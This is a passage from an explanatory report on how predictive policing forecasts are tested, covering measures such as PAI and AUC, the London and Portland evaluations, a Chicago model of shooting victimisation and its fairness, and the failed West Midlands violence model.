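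When models can flag different amounts of area, PAI tends to favour those that flag very little. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, one model finds a city's three worst hot spots, which cover 3% of the area and have 27% of the crime, for a PAI of 9. Another finds only the worst one, which covers 1% of the area and has 10% of the crime, for a PAI of 10. Joshi and colleagues propose dividing the capture rate by the flagged share of the area raised to a power between 0 and 1. A power of 0 gives the capture rate and a power of 1 gives PAI, so the analyst can choose how heavily to penalise a large flagged area.

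PAI also depends on where the analyst draws the boundary of the study area. In *Evaluation of the MPS Predictive Policing Trial*, Bryant, Azhar and colleagues (2015) give the example of a model that captures 54 of 1,286 thefts from vehicles in Reading, England, by flagging 0.314 of the town's 40.39 square kilometres, which gives a PAI of 5.4. Doubling the study area by adding farmland where no thefts occurred would raise the same forecast's PAI to 10.8. Bryant and colleagues warn that companies could use this to make their products look better. PAI also does not account for the length of the forecast period, so the scores of an eight-hour forecast and a month-long one are not comparable.

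These four measures depend on which squares a model flags, not on how much crime it predicts there, so a model that predicts half the true number of burglaries everywhere can still get a perfect PEI. To test the predicted probabilities, Joshi and colleagues suggest the average logarithmic score, which is the mean logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. They also suggest assigning a gain or loss to each type of correct and incorrect forecast, then adding these up. In their example, a false alarm counts as half the loss of a missed crime. The right ratio depends on the use, since an unneeded police stop does more harm than an unneeded window lock.

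### Why overall accuracy and AUC flatter forecasts of rare events

Overall accuracy is the share of all squares that a model correctly classifies as having a crime or not. It is almost useless to a police force when the crime is rare. It was the most common measure in the studies that Kounadi and colleagues reviewed, and only computer scientists used it.

Portland had 20 burglaries in the first week of March 2017. Dividing the city into squares 250 feet on a side gives about 65,900 squares. A useless forecast of no burglaries anywhere would have been right for at least 99.97% of them. A model that flagged 112 squares and captured one burglary would have been right for a lower share, 99.80%, because its 111 false alarms count as errors.

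The area under the curve (AUC) is harder to inflate, but it can still mislead. To compute it, an analyst lowers the model's alarm threshold step by step and plots the share of squares with crime that are flagged against the share of squares without crime that are flagged. The AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen square with crime higher than a randomly chosen square without crime. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1.

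Suppose a city has 10,000 squares, of which 20 will have a burglary next week, and patrols can cover 50. The first model ranks 998 of the 9,980 burglary-free squares above all 20 burglary squares. That is a tenth of the burglary-free squares, so the model's AUC is 0.90, but its top 50 squares include no burglary squares. The second model puts five burglary squares at the top of its list and orders the rest at random. Its AUC is about 0.63, but its top 50 squares include a quarter of the burglary squares.

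The first model would be the better choice for some services. If a council can send crime prevention leaflets to a fifth of the city, the first model's list covers all 20 burglary squares and the second model's covers about eight. The AUC summarises performance across every share of the city that a service could cover, whereas patrols usually cover only a tiny share.

In *Event-level prediction of urban crime reveals a signature of enforcement bias in US cities*, Victor Rotaru and colleagues (2022) forecast crime in Chicago a week ahead, in areas about 1,000 feet across. The model's average AUC was about 0.9, the best-known accuracy figure in the field, which news reports described as 90% accuracy. It does not mean that nine in ten crimes happened where the model predicted them, or that nine in ten of its alarms were right. Those shares would depend on how rare crime was and how many alarms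 the police could act on.

Rotaru and colleagues also used their model to study how police respond to rising crime. When they raised the crime rate in the model's input, predicted arrests rose in wealthier neighbourhoods and fell in poorer ones. They concluded that police shift resources away from disadvantaged areas when crime rises, and they reported signs of this bias in eight American cities.

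This use of a forecasting model is unusual and useful, but the experiment took place inside the model. The model learned which records tend to follow which others, and those patterns may not show how police would respond to a real rise in crime. A rise in recorded crime can also reflect more reporting. The result is a good reason to examine how a force deploys its officers, but it is weaker evidence than deployment records would be.

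### Four products in Reading and Slough

London's Metropolitan Police commissioned one of the few independent comparisons of commercial forecasting products. By late 2014, three companies were each supplying forecasts to two London boroughs, and most of the other boroughs used a model built by the force's own analysts. Bryant and colleagues could not test accuracy there because officers were already acting on the forecasts, so they used data from Reading and Slough, two nearby towns where police had not yet made significant changes in response to forecasts.

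The in-house model gave crimes from the past week a weight of 3, those from the week before 2 and those from the week before that 1. It spread each crime's weight over the area within 250 metres, with more weight close to the crime, and ranked 250-metre squares by their totals. The published report calls the four systems A to D without revealing which is which, because of the companies' confidentiality agreements.

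From 12 January to 5 April 2015, each system forecast four types of offence. The evaluators scored every forecast by eight-hour police shift. Forecasts could flag only about 0.31 square kilometres per town, or 0.8% of Reading and 1% of Slough.

| | Reading | Slough |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes in the test | 293 | 455 |
| Capture rate, worst to best system | 8.7% to 17.7% | 4.0% to 10.1% |
| PAI, worst to best system | 11.3 to 23.0 | 4.8 to 10.5 |

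In Reading, only the difference between the best and worst systems was statistically significant. In Slough, two systems did better than the other two. So at most one commercial product in Reading and two in Slough significantly outperformed the simple in-house model, and possibly none did.

The share of crimes captured depended more on the type of crime than on the choice of system. In Reading, the systems captured between 13% and 54% of thefts from the person, such as pickpocketing, but at most 5% of burglaries. There were only 77 burglaries over 252 shifts, so 5% is about four. A large proportion of one system's successful theft forecasts were in the main shopping area, where three years of records already showed a dense cluster. Bryant and colleagues did not compare the systems with a ranking of places by past counts, so the test can't show whether any of them forecast crime in Reading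 better than past counts alone.

The records were also less precise than the test required. Only 45% of burglaries and 36% of thefts from vehicles had a window of possible times that fell within one shift. The evaluators assigned each crime to the shift containing the midpoint of its window. They then repeated the analysis, dividing each crime between the possible shifts according to how much of the window fell in each, and the results barely changed. Errors in location may be more serious. Bryant and colleagues cite a study in the West Midlands that found only 31% of robberies mapped to the correct place, with an average error of 193 metres. That is more than the width of the boxes used by two of the four systems, which was about 150 metres.

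Bryant and colleagues call their results illustrative because the test was short and covered two small towns. The results are still good evidence that a product's accuracy can vary from place to place. The same software's PAI was about twice as high in Reading as in Slough, probably because crime was more concentrated in Reading.

### The Portland forecasting challenge

In 2017 the US National Institute of Justice ran a larger contest with $1.2 million in prizes. Entrants received five years of calls for service to the Portland police and had to submit their forecasts by 28 February. The institute scored the forecasts on calls made from March to May, after the deadline, so nobody could tune a model to the test data.

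Entrants could forecast burglary, car theft, street crime and all calls combined, over periods from one week to three months. They chose the size and shape of their grid cells within limits and had to flag between 0.25 and 0.75 square miles, or 0.17% to 0.51% of the city. The institute awarded separate prizes for PAI and PEI in each of three classes of entrant.

The table gives four forecasts by Mohler and Porter that won the PAI prize among large businesses. Mohler still listed an affiliation with PredPol.

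| Forecast | Incidents captured | Capture rate | PAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglary, one month | 4 of 93 | 4.3% | 25.3 |
| Car theft, two months | 41 of 543 | 7.6% | 44.5 |
| Street crime, three months | 1,253 of 8,480 | 14.8% | 87.0 |
| All calls, two months | 3,556 of 35,770 | 9.9% | 58.5 |

The street crime forecast had a very high PAI of 87 but missed 85% of street crime because it flagged only 0.17% of the city. The burglary score depends on so few events that one more burglary in the flagged cells would have raised the PAI from 25.3 to 31.6. For one-week burglary forecasts, National Institute of Justice results list a four-way tie among students and an eight-way tie for PEI among small teams. Ties like these are expected when the winners capture only one or two burglaries.

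The rules also let entrants design their forecasts around the measures. Mohler and Porter used the smallest cells allowed and rotated the grid to find the angle with the highest PAI, which raised the score of one of their street crime models from 78.8 to 85.0. Some of that gain may be useful to police, since cells that follow the streets can fit a hot spot better. But a simple ranking of past counts might have gained as much from the same rotation.

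In *Crime forecasting*, a blog post about the contest, the AI company deepsense.ai describes a sharper conflict between the measures. Its team, which won eight prizes, found that many small hot spots gave the best PAI, while a few large ones gave the best PEI. Small cells can isolate a single high-crime address, which increases crime per unit of area. Large cells average out such peaks, which lowers the maximum crime that any forecast on that grid could capture and makes it easier to come close to that maximum. The team could not maximize both measures at once, so it tossed a coin for each of its 20 forecasts to decide which one to pursue.

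The blog post adds that with only 20 burglaries in a week, a cheat could have won by staging one or two in the right places. The company did not believe anyone had done this. A police force buying software can prevent most of the other tactics by setting the grid and the flagged area itself, and by testing over enough weeks that a single burglary can't decide the result.

Flaxman and colleagues tested whether the complexity of their own entry, which won nine prizes, was worthwhile, since the contest results alone could not show this. Their model combined weighted density maps of crime in past periods with a flexible statistical surface. It beat a single density map with conventional settings in 18 of 20 forecasts, and its PEI was 0.16 higher on average. They then removed the flexible surface and kept the maps of past crime, with settings tuned for accuracy. The full model beat this simpler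 version in 75% of cases, but its PEI was only 0.05 higher on average. Most of the improvement therefore came from tuning a simple method rather than from adding the flexible surface.

The contest's crime categories do not quite match their names. The contest counted calls about recovered vehicles as car theft, so the models were partly predicting where stolen cars were found. The institute also excluded domestic violence, sex offences and juvenile offences from the data. A high score in Portland is therefore no evidence that a model could guide services for victims of those crimes.

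### Random forests and neural networks

Wheeler and Steenbeek made the comparison that the London evaluation lacked. They divided Dallas into 200-by-200-foot squares and made long-term forecasts of robbery with a random forest, a method that averaged the predictions of 500 decision trees. Each tree repeatedly split the squares by features such as nearby businesses and the make-up of the population. The random forest was far more accurate than risk terrain modelling or a kernel density map, but only slightly more accurate than counts of past robberies.

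A company could truthfully advertise such a model as greatly outperforming standard methods, even though a police analyst who already ranks squares by past robberies would gain little from it. The density map's poor result also shows that some simple methods are weaker baselines than others. Smoothing spreads risk from a dangerous corner onto quiet streets nearby, which makes the forecast less accurate when the squares are only 200 feet wide.

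Deep learning uses neural networks with many layers, which can find complicated patterns but usually need more data. The three deep-learning studies that Kounadi and colleagues reviewed each reported that deep learning performed best. One of them compared three deep networks with six other machine-learning algorithms on two-week forecasts for Portland. Such a comparison can show whether deep networks beat other learning algorithms, but not whether any of these methods beats a list of the squares with the most crime last year. Across all 32 studies, the most common baselines were autoregressive models, which predict a series from its own recent values, and logistic regression. Some studies had no baseline. None of the three deep-learning studies discussed how many crimes a network needs to become accurate, so a town with 77 burglaries in 12 weeks cannot tell from them whether it has enough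 data.

### Lasting and temporary hot spots

Past counts are hard to beat because many hot spots last for years. The crime record of a shopping centre, a nightlife street or a badly designed car park already reflects whatever makes the place risky, so adding the number of nearby bars to a model mostly explains a pattern that the counts contain. Wheeler and Steenbeek also trained a random forest on only the map coordinates of each square, and it still made excellent predictions.

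Other hot spots are temporary, such as a street that a burglar visits several times in a fortnight. Self-exciting models like PredPol's can adjust to these within a day, but a ranking based on last year's counts can't. Still, a short burst of risk often isn't enough to put a normally quiet square on a patrol list. Suppose one square averages 12 burglaries a year, or 0.23 a week. Another averages two a year, or 0.04 a week, but had a break-in yesterday. If each burglary triggers 0.2 more on average, with a mean delay of ten days, the break-in adds about 0.10 to the coming week. That brings the second square's expected total to 0.14, so a self-exciting model would still rank the first square higher, as would a list of annual counts.

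The two kinds of hot spot can also overlap. Joshi and colleagues cite 1995 research that found hot spots form and fade over short periods but tend to recur in the same places. When a temporary hot spot forms in a place with a long record of crime, the baseline already forecasts crime there.

The Portland models relied heavily on old records too. In the random forest that Mohler and Porter used for car theft, the count from more than 14 months earlier was almost four times as important as the count from the past two months. The older count covers several years and so contains more thefts, which explains part of the difference.

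Complicated models have the best chance of improving on past counts when a crime is rare. A square with one burglary in three years may be risky or just unlucky, and other information can help when its own record isn't enough to tell which. In Mohler and Porter's random forest, burglary forecasts depended more on other kinds of calls than on past burglaries. Flaxman and colleagues' model also improved most on the density map for rare crimes and short periods, although luck affects the scores of those forecasts most.

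How long hot spots last should affect how a city uses a forecast. If a hot spot has lasted for ten years, the city doesn't need a daily forecast to find it, and better lighting or a redesigned car park may suit it better than a patrol that changes every shift. A daily forecast is worth paying for only if it finds enough temporary hot spots that an annual list misses, and if officers can reach them in time.

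### The same missing crimes in training and test records

A model can do very well in all these tests and still send patrols or services to the wrong places, because the training and test records usually miss the same crimes. In the earlier example, police record 30 of 100 burglaries a year in area A and 42 of 60 in area B. Suppose these figures are the same in the training and test years, the areas are equal in size, and the city can cover only one of them.

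| Area flagged | Share of recorded burglaries captured | PEI on recorded burglaries | Share of actual burglaries captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 42% | 0.71 | 62.5% |
| B | 58% | 1.00 | 37.5% |

The model trained on the records flags B and gets a perfect PEI. A model given the true number of burglaries would flag A and score lower. In Akpinar and colleagues' simulation of Bogotá, the model that missed Usaquén would probably have passed a test against reported crime, because it closely resembled the process that generated the reports.

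A test on past data can detect a change in reporting or recording, but the result is likely to look like a change in crime. A model trained before police in England and Wales improved their recording of violence would predict less violence than police later recorded, so it would score worse on the test even if the amount of violence had stayed the same.

The best available check is to score the forecast against records that depend less on the police. Calls for service, as used in Portland, enter the data whether or not an officer later records a crime, but they miss victims who never call. Hospital data on gunshot wounds or assaults can capture some of those victims, and a local victim survey can test forecasts for whole districts, though not for single blocks. If a model's ranking of areas roughly matches several of these sources, the case for using it is stronger. If it does well only on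 police data, a council that wants to reach victims who don't call the police has little reason to rely on it.

### Patrols in the test data

Test records also reflect what the police were doing at the time, so a forecast's score can change without the forecast being any better or worse. Suppose a forecast flags 1% of a city, and without patrols 20 of the city's 100 crimes would have happened there, for a PAI of 20. If patrols prevent five of those crimes, the records contain 15 crimes in the flagged squares out of 95 overall, and the PAI falls to 15.8. If the patrols prevent nothing but discover five drug offences that would otherwise have gone unrecorded, the records contain 25 out of 105, and the PAI rises to 23.8.

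Past patrols can distort a comparison between a model already in use and a possible replacement, because officers have been patrolling the squares that the current model flagged but not those that only the new one would have chosen. The current model will look worse than it is for burglary, where patrols mainly prevent crime, and better than it is for drug offences, where patrols mainly add records. A force that relies on such a test could replace a good burglary model because the patrols it guided had prevented burglaries.

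How much this matters depends on how long officers spend in the flagged squares. Bryant and colleagues collected rough estimates from London boroughs, which varied widely but were typically about 10 minutes per eight-hour shift on foot and 20 minutes by car. Patrols that short may not have changed the records much. But officers spent more time in squares they already regarded as hot spots, so any distortion would have been greatest in the places a model was most likely to flag.

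Testing in a town that has never used forecasts, as in Reading, avoids distortion from forecasts but not from ordinary policing. Officers have always spent more time in some streets than in others, and no town has records of the crime it would have had without police. An analyst with patrol logs can at least check whether the results change when the test leaves out the most heavily patrolled squares. Field trials can go further by randomly assigning some flagged squares to receive no extra patrols.

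## Tests of forecasts about people on past data

Analysts can test forecasts about people the same way as forecasts about places, by training a model on older records and checking what later happened to the people it scored. Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues used Chicago police records to predict who would be shot in the next 18 months (*Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It*, 2022). They revised their results in July 2024, before the study appeared in the *Review of Economics and Statistics*.

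### Predicting injuries instead of arrests

Heller and colleagues rejected arrest for a shooting, the obvious target for a model of gun violence, because most shootings in Chicago do not lead to an arrest. In the first half of the 2010s, police made an arrest in fewer than 10% of non-fatal shootings and in under half of homicides.

If police arrest shooters from one group more readily than those from another, a model trained on arrests will overrate the first group's risk, and testing it against later arrests will not reveal the error. This problem may be large in the risk scores that courts already use. In *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023) calculated four such scores for people with arrest records in Harris County, Texas. Black people scored 0.5 to 2.8 percentage points higher than White people with similar arrest records.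 The gap grew to 4.5 to 11.0 points when they instead matched people on estimated offending, which included simulated offences that had not led to arrest.

Police records include gunshot injuries far more reliably than the names of the shooters. Illinois law requires medical staff to report these injuries, and in surveys of jail inmates who had been shot, almost all said they had sought medical care. Heller and colleagues also compared police counts for 2018 with those of the Gun Violence Archive, an independent group. The police counted 2,876 victims and the archive 2,906. The archive gets some of its information from the police, which makes the close match weaker evidence that police records are reliable.

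A second check uses the share of gunshot victims who die. If police missed many non-fatal injuries, deaths would make up an unusually large share of their records. In Chicago's records for 2014 to 2019, the share was 14% to 18% a year, compared with 22% nationally, based on death records and hospital data. This suggests that Chicago's police miss few victims, assuming gunshot wounds are about equally deadly everywhere.

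The scores predict the risk of being shot, which limits their use. Of the 500 people with the highest scores, police arrested 32 for a shooting during the test period, which is 32 times the average rate among people with scores. But most shootings lead to no arrest, so nobody knows how many of the 500 shot someone. Heller and colleagues say their results give no reason to treat the risk of being shot as interchangeable with the risk of shooting someone. In the published version, they write that legal, ethical and practical barriers should prevent the use of such predictions to target people for law enforcement, and they propose using the predictions to offer social services.

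### Keeping the future out of the training data

The study drew on 12.7 million police records from 1999 to 2019. Arrest records carry a number that identifies the person, but most victim records do not, and 73% of them also lack a date of birth. A matching program therefore estimated which records belonged to the same person. Only people with at least one arrest or two reports as a victim in the previous 50 months could receive a score.

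The researchers used a gradient boosting machine, which builds decision trees one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The model used 1,411 features for each person, including age, race, local police beat, and past arrests and victimisations. Many described the records of the person's associates, meaning people arrested in the same incident as them or linked to them through an incident as victim and suspect.

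Analysts often test such models by assigning people to training and test sets at random. That would have been a mistake in Chicago because violence spreads through groups of people who know each other. Suppose two friends are shot in the same feud, and one is in the training set and the other in the test set. The model can learn from one friend's shooting that people with these associates were in danger during those months. It will then appear to have predicted the other friend's shooting, using information that nobody would have had in advance.

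Heller and colleagues avoided this form of leakage by splitting the data by time. They set four prediction dates, each followed by an 18-month outcome period. They trained the model on the first two periods, used the third to choose its settings and tested it on the fourth, which began on 1 April 2018. They counted a link between two people only if it was already in the records on the prediction date, and they criticised an influential earlier model of gun violence in social networks because some of its links came from arrests made after the date when help would have had to begin.

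Someone with frequent police contact could still appear in both the training and test periods. To check whether this had inflated the results, the researchers retrained the model without the earlier records of anyone in the test group. Among the 4,244 people with the highest scores, the number of victims fell only from 486 to 476.

They also varied the outcome period from six months to two years and reached similar conclusions. But every test began on the same date in the same city. The number of people shot in Chicago had risen by 46% between 2015 and 2016, and the study does not show how accurate the probabilities would have been in a year with such a rise.

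### Accuracy among the people with the highest scores

Overall accuracy and the AUC can be misleading for shootings, as they are for burglaries, because victims are rare and a programme might have room for only a few hundred of the 327,181 people scored. Heller and colleagues therefore reported precision and recall for the people with the highest predicted risk. Precision is the share of this group who were shot, like the hit rate of a place forecast. Recall is the share of all victims who were in the group, like the capture rate.

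| People on the list | Shot within 18 months | Precision | Recall, victims with a score | Recall, all victims in the city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 500 | 83 | 16.6% | 2.9% | 2.0% |
| Top 4,244 | 486 | 11.5% | 17.2% | 11.5% |
| Everyone with a score | 2,827 | 0.9% | 100% | 66.6% |

The second cut-off equals the number of people shot in the whole city during the period. For the top 500, the 95% confidence interval for precision runs from 13.4% to 20.0%. The interval allows for chance in who was shot but not for variation from rebuilding the model.

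The 500 people ranked highest were 106 times as likely to be shot as the average Chicagoan, yet only 83 of them (16.6%) were shot during the 18 months. In the invented example of mentoring places and police stops, an offer of mentoring made sense above a risk of 10% and a stop only above 50%, so a risk of 16.6% would justify the offer but not the stop.

The model missed most victims. One third of them, 1,417 people, had no score because they had too little recent contact with the police. Most of the others had scores too low for either list. Victims in the top 4,244 averaged 2.1 arrests in the year before the forecast, while scored victims outside that group averaged 0.2. The model finds people the police already deal with often, so a city relying on it alone would overlook victims who were not in police records.

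Even so, a short list could be valuable because shootings are so harmful. Heller and colleagues put the social cost of a gunshot injury at about $2.3 million. If a programme halved the risk for the top 500, it would prevent about 41 injuries, which would justify spending up to $190,900 per person. The model cannot show whether any programme would achieve this, because it predicts risk under the services, policing and imprisonment that already existed.

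A good ranking also makes it easier to find out which programmes work. To detect a halving of risk, a trial would need 680 participants if they had the average risk of the top 1% of people scored, and 1,092 if they came from the next percentile down. The READI field trial in Chicago used a closely related model to find some of its participants.

### Simpler models and the information they need

A police department or charity may prefer a model that its staff can explain. Heller and colleagues compared the full model with simpler ones, including ordinary linear regression, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds the results. The table gives the number of victims among the 4,244 people each model ranked highest.

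| Model | Victims found |
|---|---|
| Boosted trees, all features except race | 501 |
| Boosted trees, all 1,411 features | 486 |
| Boosted trees, no information on associates | 483 |
| Boosted trees, ten features | 464 |
| Boosted trees, the person's own arrests only | 446 |
| Linear regression, all features | 443 |
| Linear regression, ten features and their combinations in pairs | 439 |
| Boosted trees, all features except the person's own arrests | 432 |
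| Linear regression, ten features | 419 |
| Boosted trees, demographic features only | 338 |

Linear regression found 91% as many victims as the full model when it used all the features, and 86% as many when it used ten. Some of these differences could be due to chance, because the full model's confidence interval runs from 444 to 527 victims. For a list of 500 people, the model that used only a person's own arrests found 88 victims, five more than the full model, but the study was too small to distinguish the methods reliably at that list size.

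Leaving out race made no meaningful difference, which matters in the United States because many legal scholars think using race in such a model is unconstitutional. A city also did not need records of people's associates, which raise separate privacy problems, because they added little to a model that already had each person's arrests.

The last row of the table shows that a model using only people's age, sex, race and police beats found 70% as many victims as the full model. Much of the ranking therefore reflects which groups and places have the most shootings. Individual records improve the forecasts, but a person's place on the list still depends partly on traits shared with thousands of people who will never be shot.

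### Correct averages and wrong rankings

The researchers tested whether the model exaggerates the risk to Black men, as critics of police data would expect, since Black men appear in the records more often than other people. They checked calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, within each racial group. The table uses their counts. The number of predicted victims is the sum of the risk scores of everyone in the group, so in a perfectly calibrated model it would match the column before it, apart from chance.

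| Group | Victims in the city | Victims with a score | Victims predicted by the scores | People in the top 4,244 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 2,982 | 2,211 | 2,025 | 3,868 |
| Black women | 449 | 227 | 184 | 1 |
| Hispanic men | 577 | 312 | 354 | 370 |
| Hispanic women | 88 | 35 | 32 | 0 |
| White men | 72 | 32 | 41 | 5 |
| White women | 16 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| Other or unknown | 60 | 4 | 11 | 0 |

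The scores underestimated the risk to Black men, predicting about 8% fewer victims than there were, and overestimated the risk to Hispanic men, predicting 13% more. The pattern was similar near the top of the ranking. Black men in the top 4,244 had an average predicted risk of 11.3%, and 11.7% of them were shot. Hispanic men in that group had an average predicted risk of 10.8%, and 8.6% were shot, but there were only 370 of them, so that gap could be chance.

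Heller and colleagues attribute this result to the choice of target. Arrest records may exaggerate the offending of one group relative to another, but if injuries are measured equally well for everyone, the model can learn how strongly an arrest predicts injury in each group. If an arrest is a weaker predictor of injury for Black men because police arrest them more readily, the model can give their arrests less weight.

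A model can predict a group's average risk correctly and still misjudge individuals in it. Suppose that 200 men have the same arrest record and the model gives each a 10% risk of being shot. Half live on streets where officers make arrests for minor matters, and their true risk is 6%. The other half live where officers seldom make arrests, so the same record indicates more serious trouble, and their true risk is 14%. About 20 of the 200 will be shot, as predicted, so the model will pass a calibration test. But a programme with a 12% cut-off will turn away all 200, including the 100 whose true risk is above it.

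The model can correct for such a difference if one of its features reveals it. Police beats may partly reveal it, but Chicago has only 277, and officers can treat people differently within a beat. If nothing in the data distinguishes the two kinds of street, the researchers cannot detect the error by comparing averages for Black, Hispanic and White people.

A single cut-off would also under-represent some groups of victims. Black men made up 70% of the city's victims but 91% of the top 4,244. Women were about 13% of victims, but the list included only one woman. Older Black men were the largest group of victims, but they were under-represented too. Heller and colleagues suggest that shootings in domestic disputes may be harder to predict from police data, but they could not check this because their records do not describe the circumstances of shootings.

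Missing scores add to the imbalance. About a quarter of Black male victims had no score, compared with nearly half of Hispanic male victims and about half of Black female victims. Lowering the cut-off would not reach people without scores, so a city would need other ways of finding them, such as referrals from hospitals or domestic violence services.

### Why calibrated scores produce unequal error rates

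People who disagree about whether a risk score is fair often use different tests of fairness. One test is whether a score means the same thing for every group, so that about half the people given a 50% risk have the outcome, whichever group they belong to. Another is whether the model makes mistakes equally often for each group. When the outcome is more common in some groups than in others, a model generally cannot pass both tests.

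The reason is arithmetic. Consider a group of N people, of whom a share p will be shot. This share is the base rate. A programme flags some people in the group, with precision v and recall r. The flagged people include rpN future victims. Since victims make up a share v of the flagged people, the programme flags rpN/v people in all, and rpN(1 − v)/v of them will not be shot. Dividing by the (1 − p)N people in the group who will not be shot gives the false positive rate, the share of non-victims whom the programme wrongly flags:

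f = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × r.

If two groups have the same precision and recall but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the programme never flags anyone wrongly. In that case, precision is 1 and both false positive rates are zero.

The invented example below uses a model with only two scores. In both groups, a high score means a 50% risk and a low score means a 5% risk, so the model is perfectly calibrated. The programme flags everyone with a high score.

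| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 900 | 900 |
| High score | 300, of whom 150 are shot | 100, of whom 50 are shot |
| Low score | 600, of whom 30 are shot | 800, of whom 40 are shot |
| Base rate | 20% | 10% |
| False positive rate | 150 of 720, or 20.8% | 50 of 810, or 6.2% |
| Victims missed | 30 of 180, or 17% | 40 of 90, or 44% |

People who are in no danger are more than three times as likely to be flagged in Group 1 as in Group 2, but the programme misses a much larger share of Group 2's victims. Group 1 therefore has the stronger complaint if a flag leads to police stops, and Group 2 has the stronger complaint if it leads to help.

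The programme could equalise the false positive rates by also flagging 125 people in Group 2 with low scores. It would then flag 225 people in that group, of whom about 56 would be shot. Flagged people would have a 25% risk in Group 2 and a 50% risk in Group 1, and some people in Group 2 would get places ahead of people in Group 1 with the same score.

The Chicago model produces the same pattern. Among men with scores, the list of the 4,244 at highest risk included about 2.9% of the Black men and 0.7% of the Hispanic men who were not shot. It missed about 80% of the Black men and 90% of the Hispanic men who were shot. An auditor who looked only at false positives would conclude that the model was biased against Black men, even though Black men on the list were at least as likely to be shot as Hispanic men on it.

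Heller and colleagues cite work from 2017 by Alexandra Chouldechova and by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues for the general result that definitions of fairness can conflict. They do not say that their own model is fair. Its fairness depends on how a city uses the scores to decide who is offered services, and on whether the city's present method is better. They could not make that comparison because no systematic data exist on how Chicago allocates these services.

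The arithmetic applies only if the base rates are real. For gunshot injuries, there is good reason to think they are. If the target is arrest, part of the difference in base rates may come from how the police make arrests, and a calibrated score would then be accurate only about who gets arrested.

### The failure of England's "Most Serious Violence" model

A model can also score well on past data because of a programming mistake. The National Data Analytics Solution, a programme that West Midlands Police led with Home Office backing, built a model called Most Serious Violence. The model's history is unusually well documented because the force submits such projects to an ethics committee and the office of the police and crime commissioner (PCC) publishes the papers. The PCC is the elected official who oversees the force.

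In November 2019 the team wanted to predict which people already known to the police would commit their first serious violent offence with a gun or knife within two years. A prediction counted as correct only if the person was later charged. The model used records of crimes, custody, intelligence and organised crime groups. The developers left out ethnicity, gender and location to reduce bias.

The team trained the model on data from before 2014 and tested it on data from 2015 and 2016. According to West Midlands PCC's *Ethics Committee Briefing Note* (2019), the model's precision was 54% in the West Midlands and 74% in West Yorkshire. The team found no significant problems with the data and described the model as nearly ready for use.

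West Midlands PCC's *Minutes and Advice* (2019) records that committee members thought 54% was too low. A police superintendent replied that only about 1,300 of the 2.4 million people in the data, or 0.05%, committed a first offence of this kind, so a list on which more than half did so would be an unprecedented opportunity. But a precision of 54% was suspiciously high, at about 1,000 times the base rate. Chicago's top 500 had 106 times the risk of an average resident. The two populations are not strictly comparable, but such a large advantage was a reason to look for leakage.

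The committee asked whether the police already knew that the people on the list were dangerous, and what the model added to officers' judgement. It voted unanimously to request more information before giving its advice.

Four months later the team reported that, while preparing the model for live use, it had found a coding error in the definition of the training data. According to West Midlands PCC's *National Data Analytics Solution Submission to WMP Ethics Committee, March 2020* (2020), the available data could not identify people before a first gun or knife offence "with any degree of precision". By July the team had concluded that the true precision was significantly lower than the 54% and 74% it had first reported.

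The published papers do not explain the error, but a mistake of this kind could go undetected in a test on later data. For example, a program might build each person's history up to the date of the charge instead of the date of the forecast. The history would then include the arrest for the offence that the model is supposed to predict. If the same program prepares the test data, the model will do well on the test too. To catch such a mistake, someone has to rebuild the data independently or run the model on live records and wait for the outcomes.

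In the committee's responses, West Midlands PCC's *Ethics Committee* (2020), one member warned that an inaccurate model could have led to coercive action against people without reasonable basis. The police answered that they would have made every effort to avoid coercion based on the model alone. The committee also advised the team to assess, while working on any new version, whether models that predict violence have an underlying problem, such as relevant information missing from police data.

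It also called for results in plain numbers, showing how many people a model would identify, how many of those would be wrong, and how many people it would miss. For Chicago's top 500, the statement would be that the model identifies 500 of the 327,181 people with a score, and 417 of those 500 will not be shot. It misses 2,744 people with a score who will be shot, and another 1,417 victims have no score.

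### A new target for the same model

The West Midlands team improved precision by broadening the definition of the outcome it was forecasting. West Midlands PCC's *National Data Analytics Solution Submission to the WMP Ethics Committee July 2020* (2020) compares five versions of the definition. The version with the best results no longer required the offence to be a first one or to involve a weapon. In a population of about 400,000, 1.9% met this definition, compared with 0.05% under the old one.

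The easier target was also less useful for prevention. The original aim was to reach people before their first serious offence, but the new model could give high scores to people who had already committed one. The team acknowledged that the police had already tried to prevent violence by many of them. Higher precision after a change of target therefore does not mean that the model has become better at its original task.

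The team also compared the new model with the force's own method, using a reconstruction of one month's selection by Project Guardian, a West Midlands Police project against knife crime. Of the 65 people selected, 24 (37%) committed serious violence within two years. The model rated 29 of the 65 as having an elevated risk, and 13 of those 29 (45%) committed serious violence in the same period. The team took this as a sign that the model could help officers choose among people already on their list.

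The figures only weakly support that conclusion. Among the 36 people whom the model did not rate as elevated, 11 (31%) also committed serious violence. With such small groups, the difference between 45% and 31% could easily be due to chance. If Guardian had worked only with the 29, it would have missed 11 of the 24 future offenders. The team called the results preliminary because they came from one snapshot of old data.

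The programme later paused the model, according to West Midlands PCC's *National Data Analytics Solution* (2022). Funding for the whole programme ended in September 2022, and West Midlands PCC's *Ethics Committee Minutes and Advice 09.11.22* (2023) record that staff deleted its data the following month. The committee and the team had stopped an unreliable model before officers acted on it, but the first test on past data had not revealed the problem.

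### How well police officers predict

The committee's question about officers' judgement applies to any forecast about a person. If a force does not use a model, someone still has to decide who gets protection or help, and a model with modest accuracy may be better or worse than that person's judgement.

Police in England and Wales routinely make such predictions in domestic abuse cases, where they must judge how likely serious repeat abuse is. Grogger, Jordan and Kirchmaier (2026) measured how well officers predict this in *Explaining the Predictive Performance of Police in Cases of Domestic Abuse*. Officers have little to help them beyond a questionnaire that the researchers describe as flawed.

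Forecasts about people are hard to test on past data because the police may prevent the outcome they predicted, just as patrols may prevent burglaries. Suppose an officer rates 100 abuse cases as high risk and 100 as standard risk. Without police action, serious abuse would recur in 30 of the high-risk cases and 20 of the standard-risk cases. The police then protect the victims in the high-risk cases and prevent half of the repeat abuse. The records show 15 recurrences among the high-risk cases and 20 among the others, so the officer's correct ranking looks wrong.

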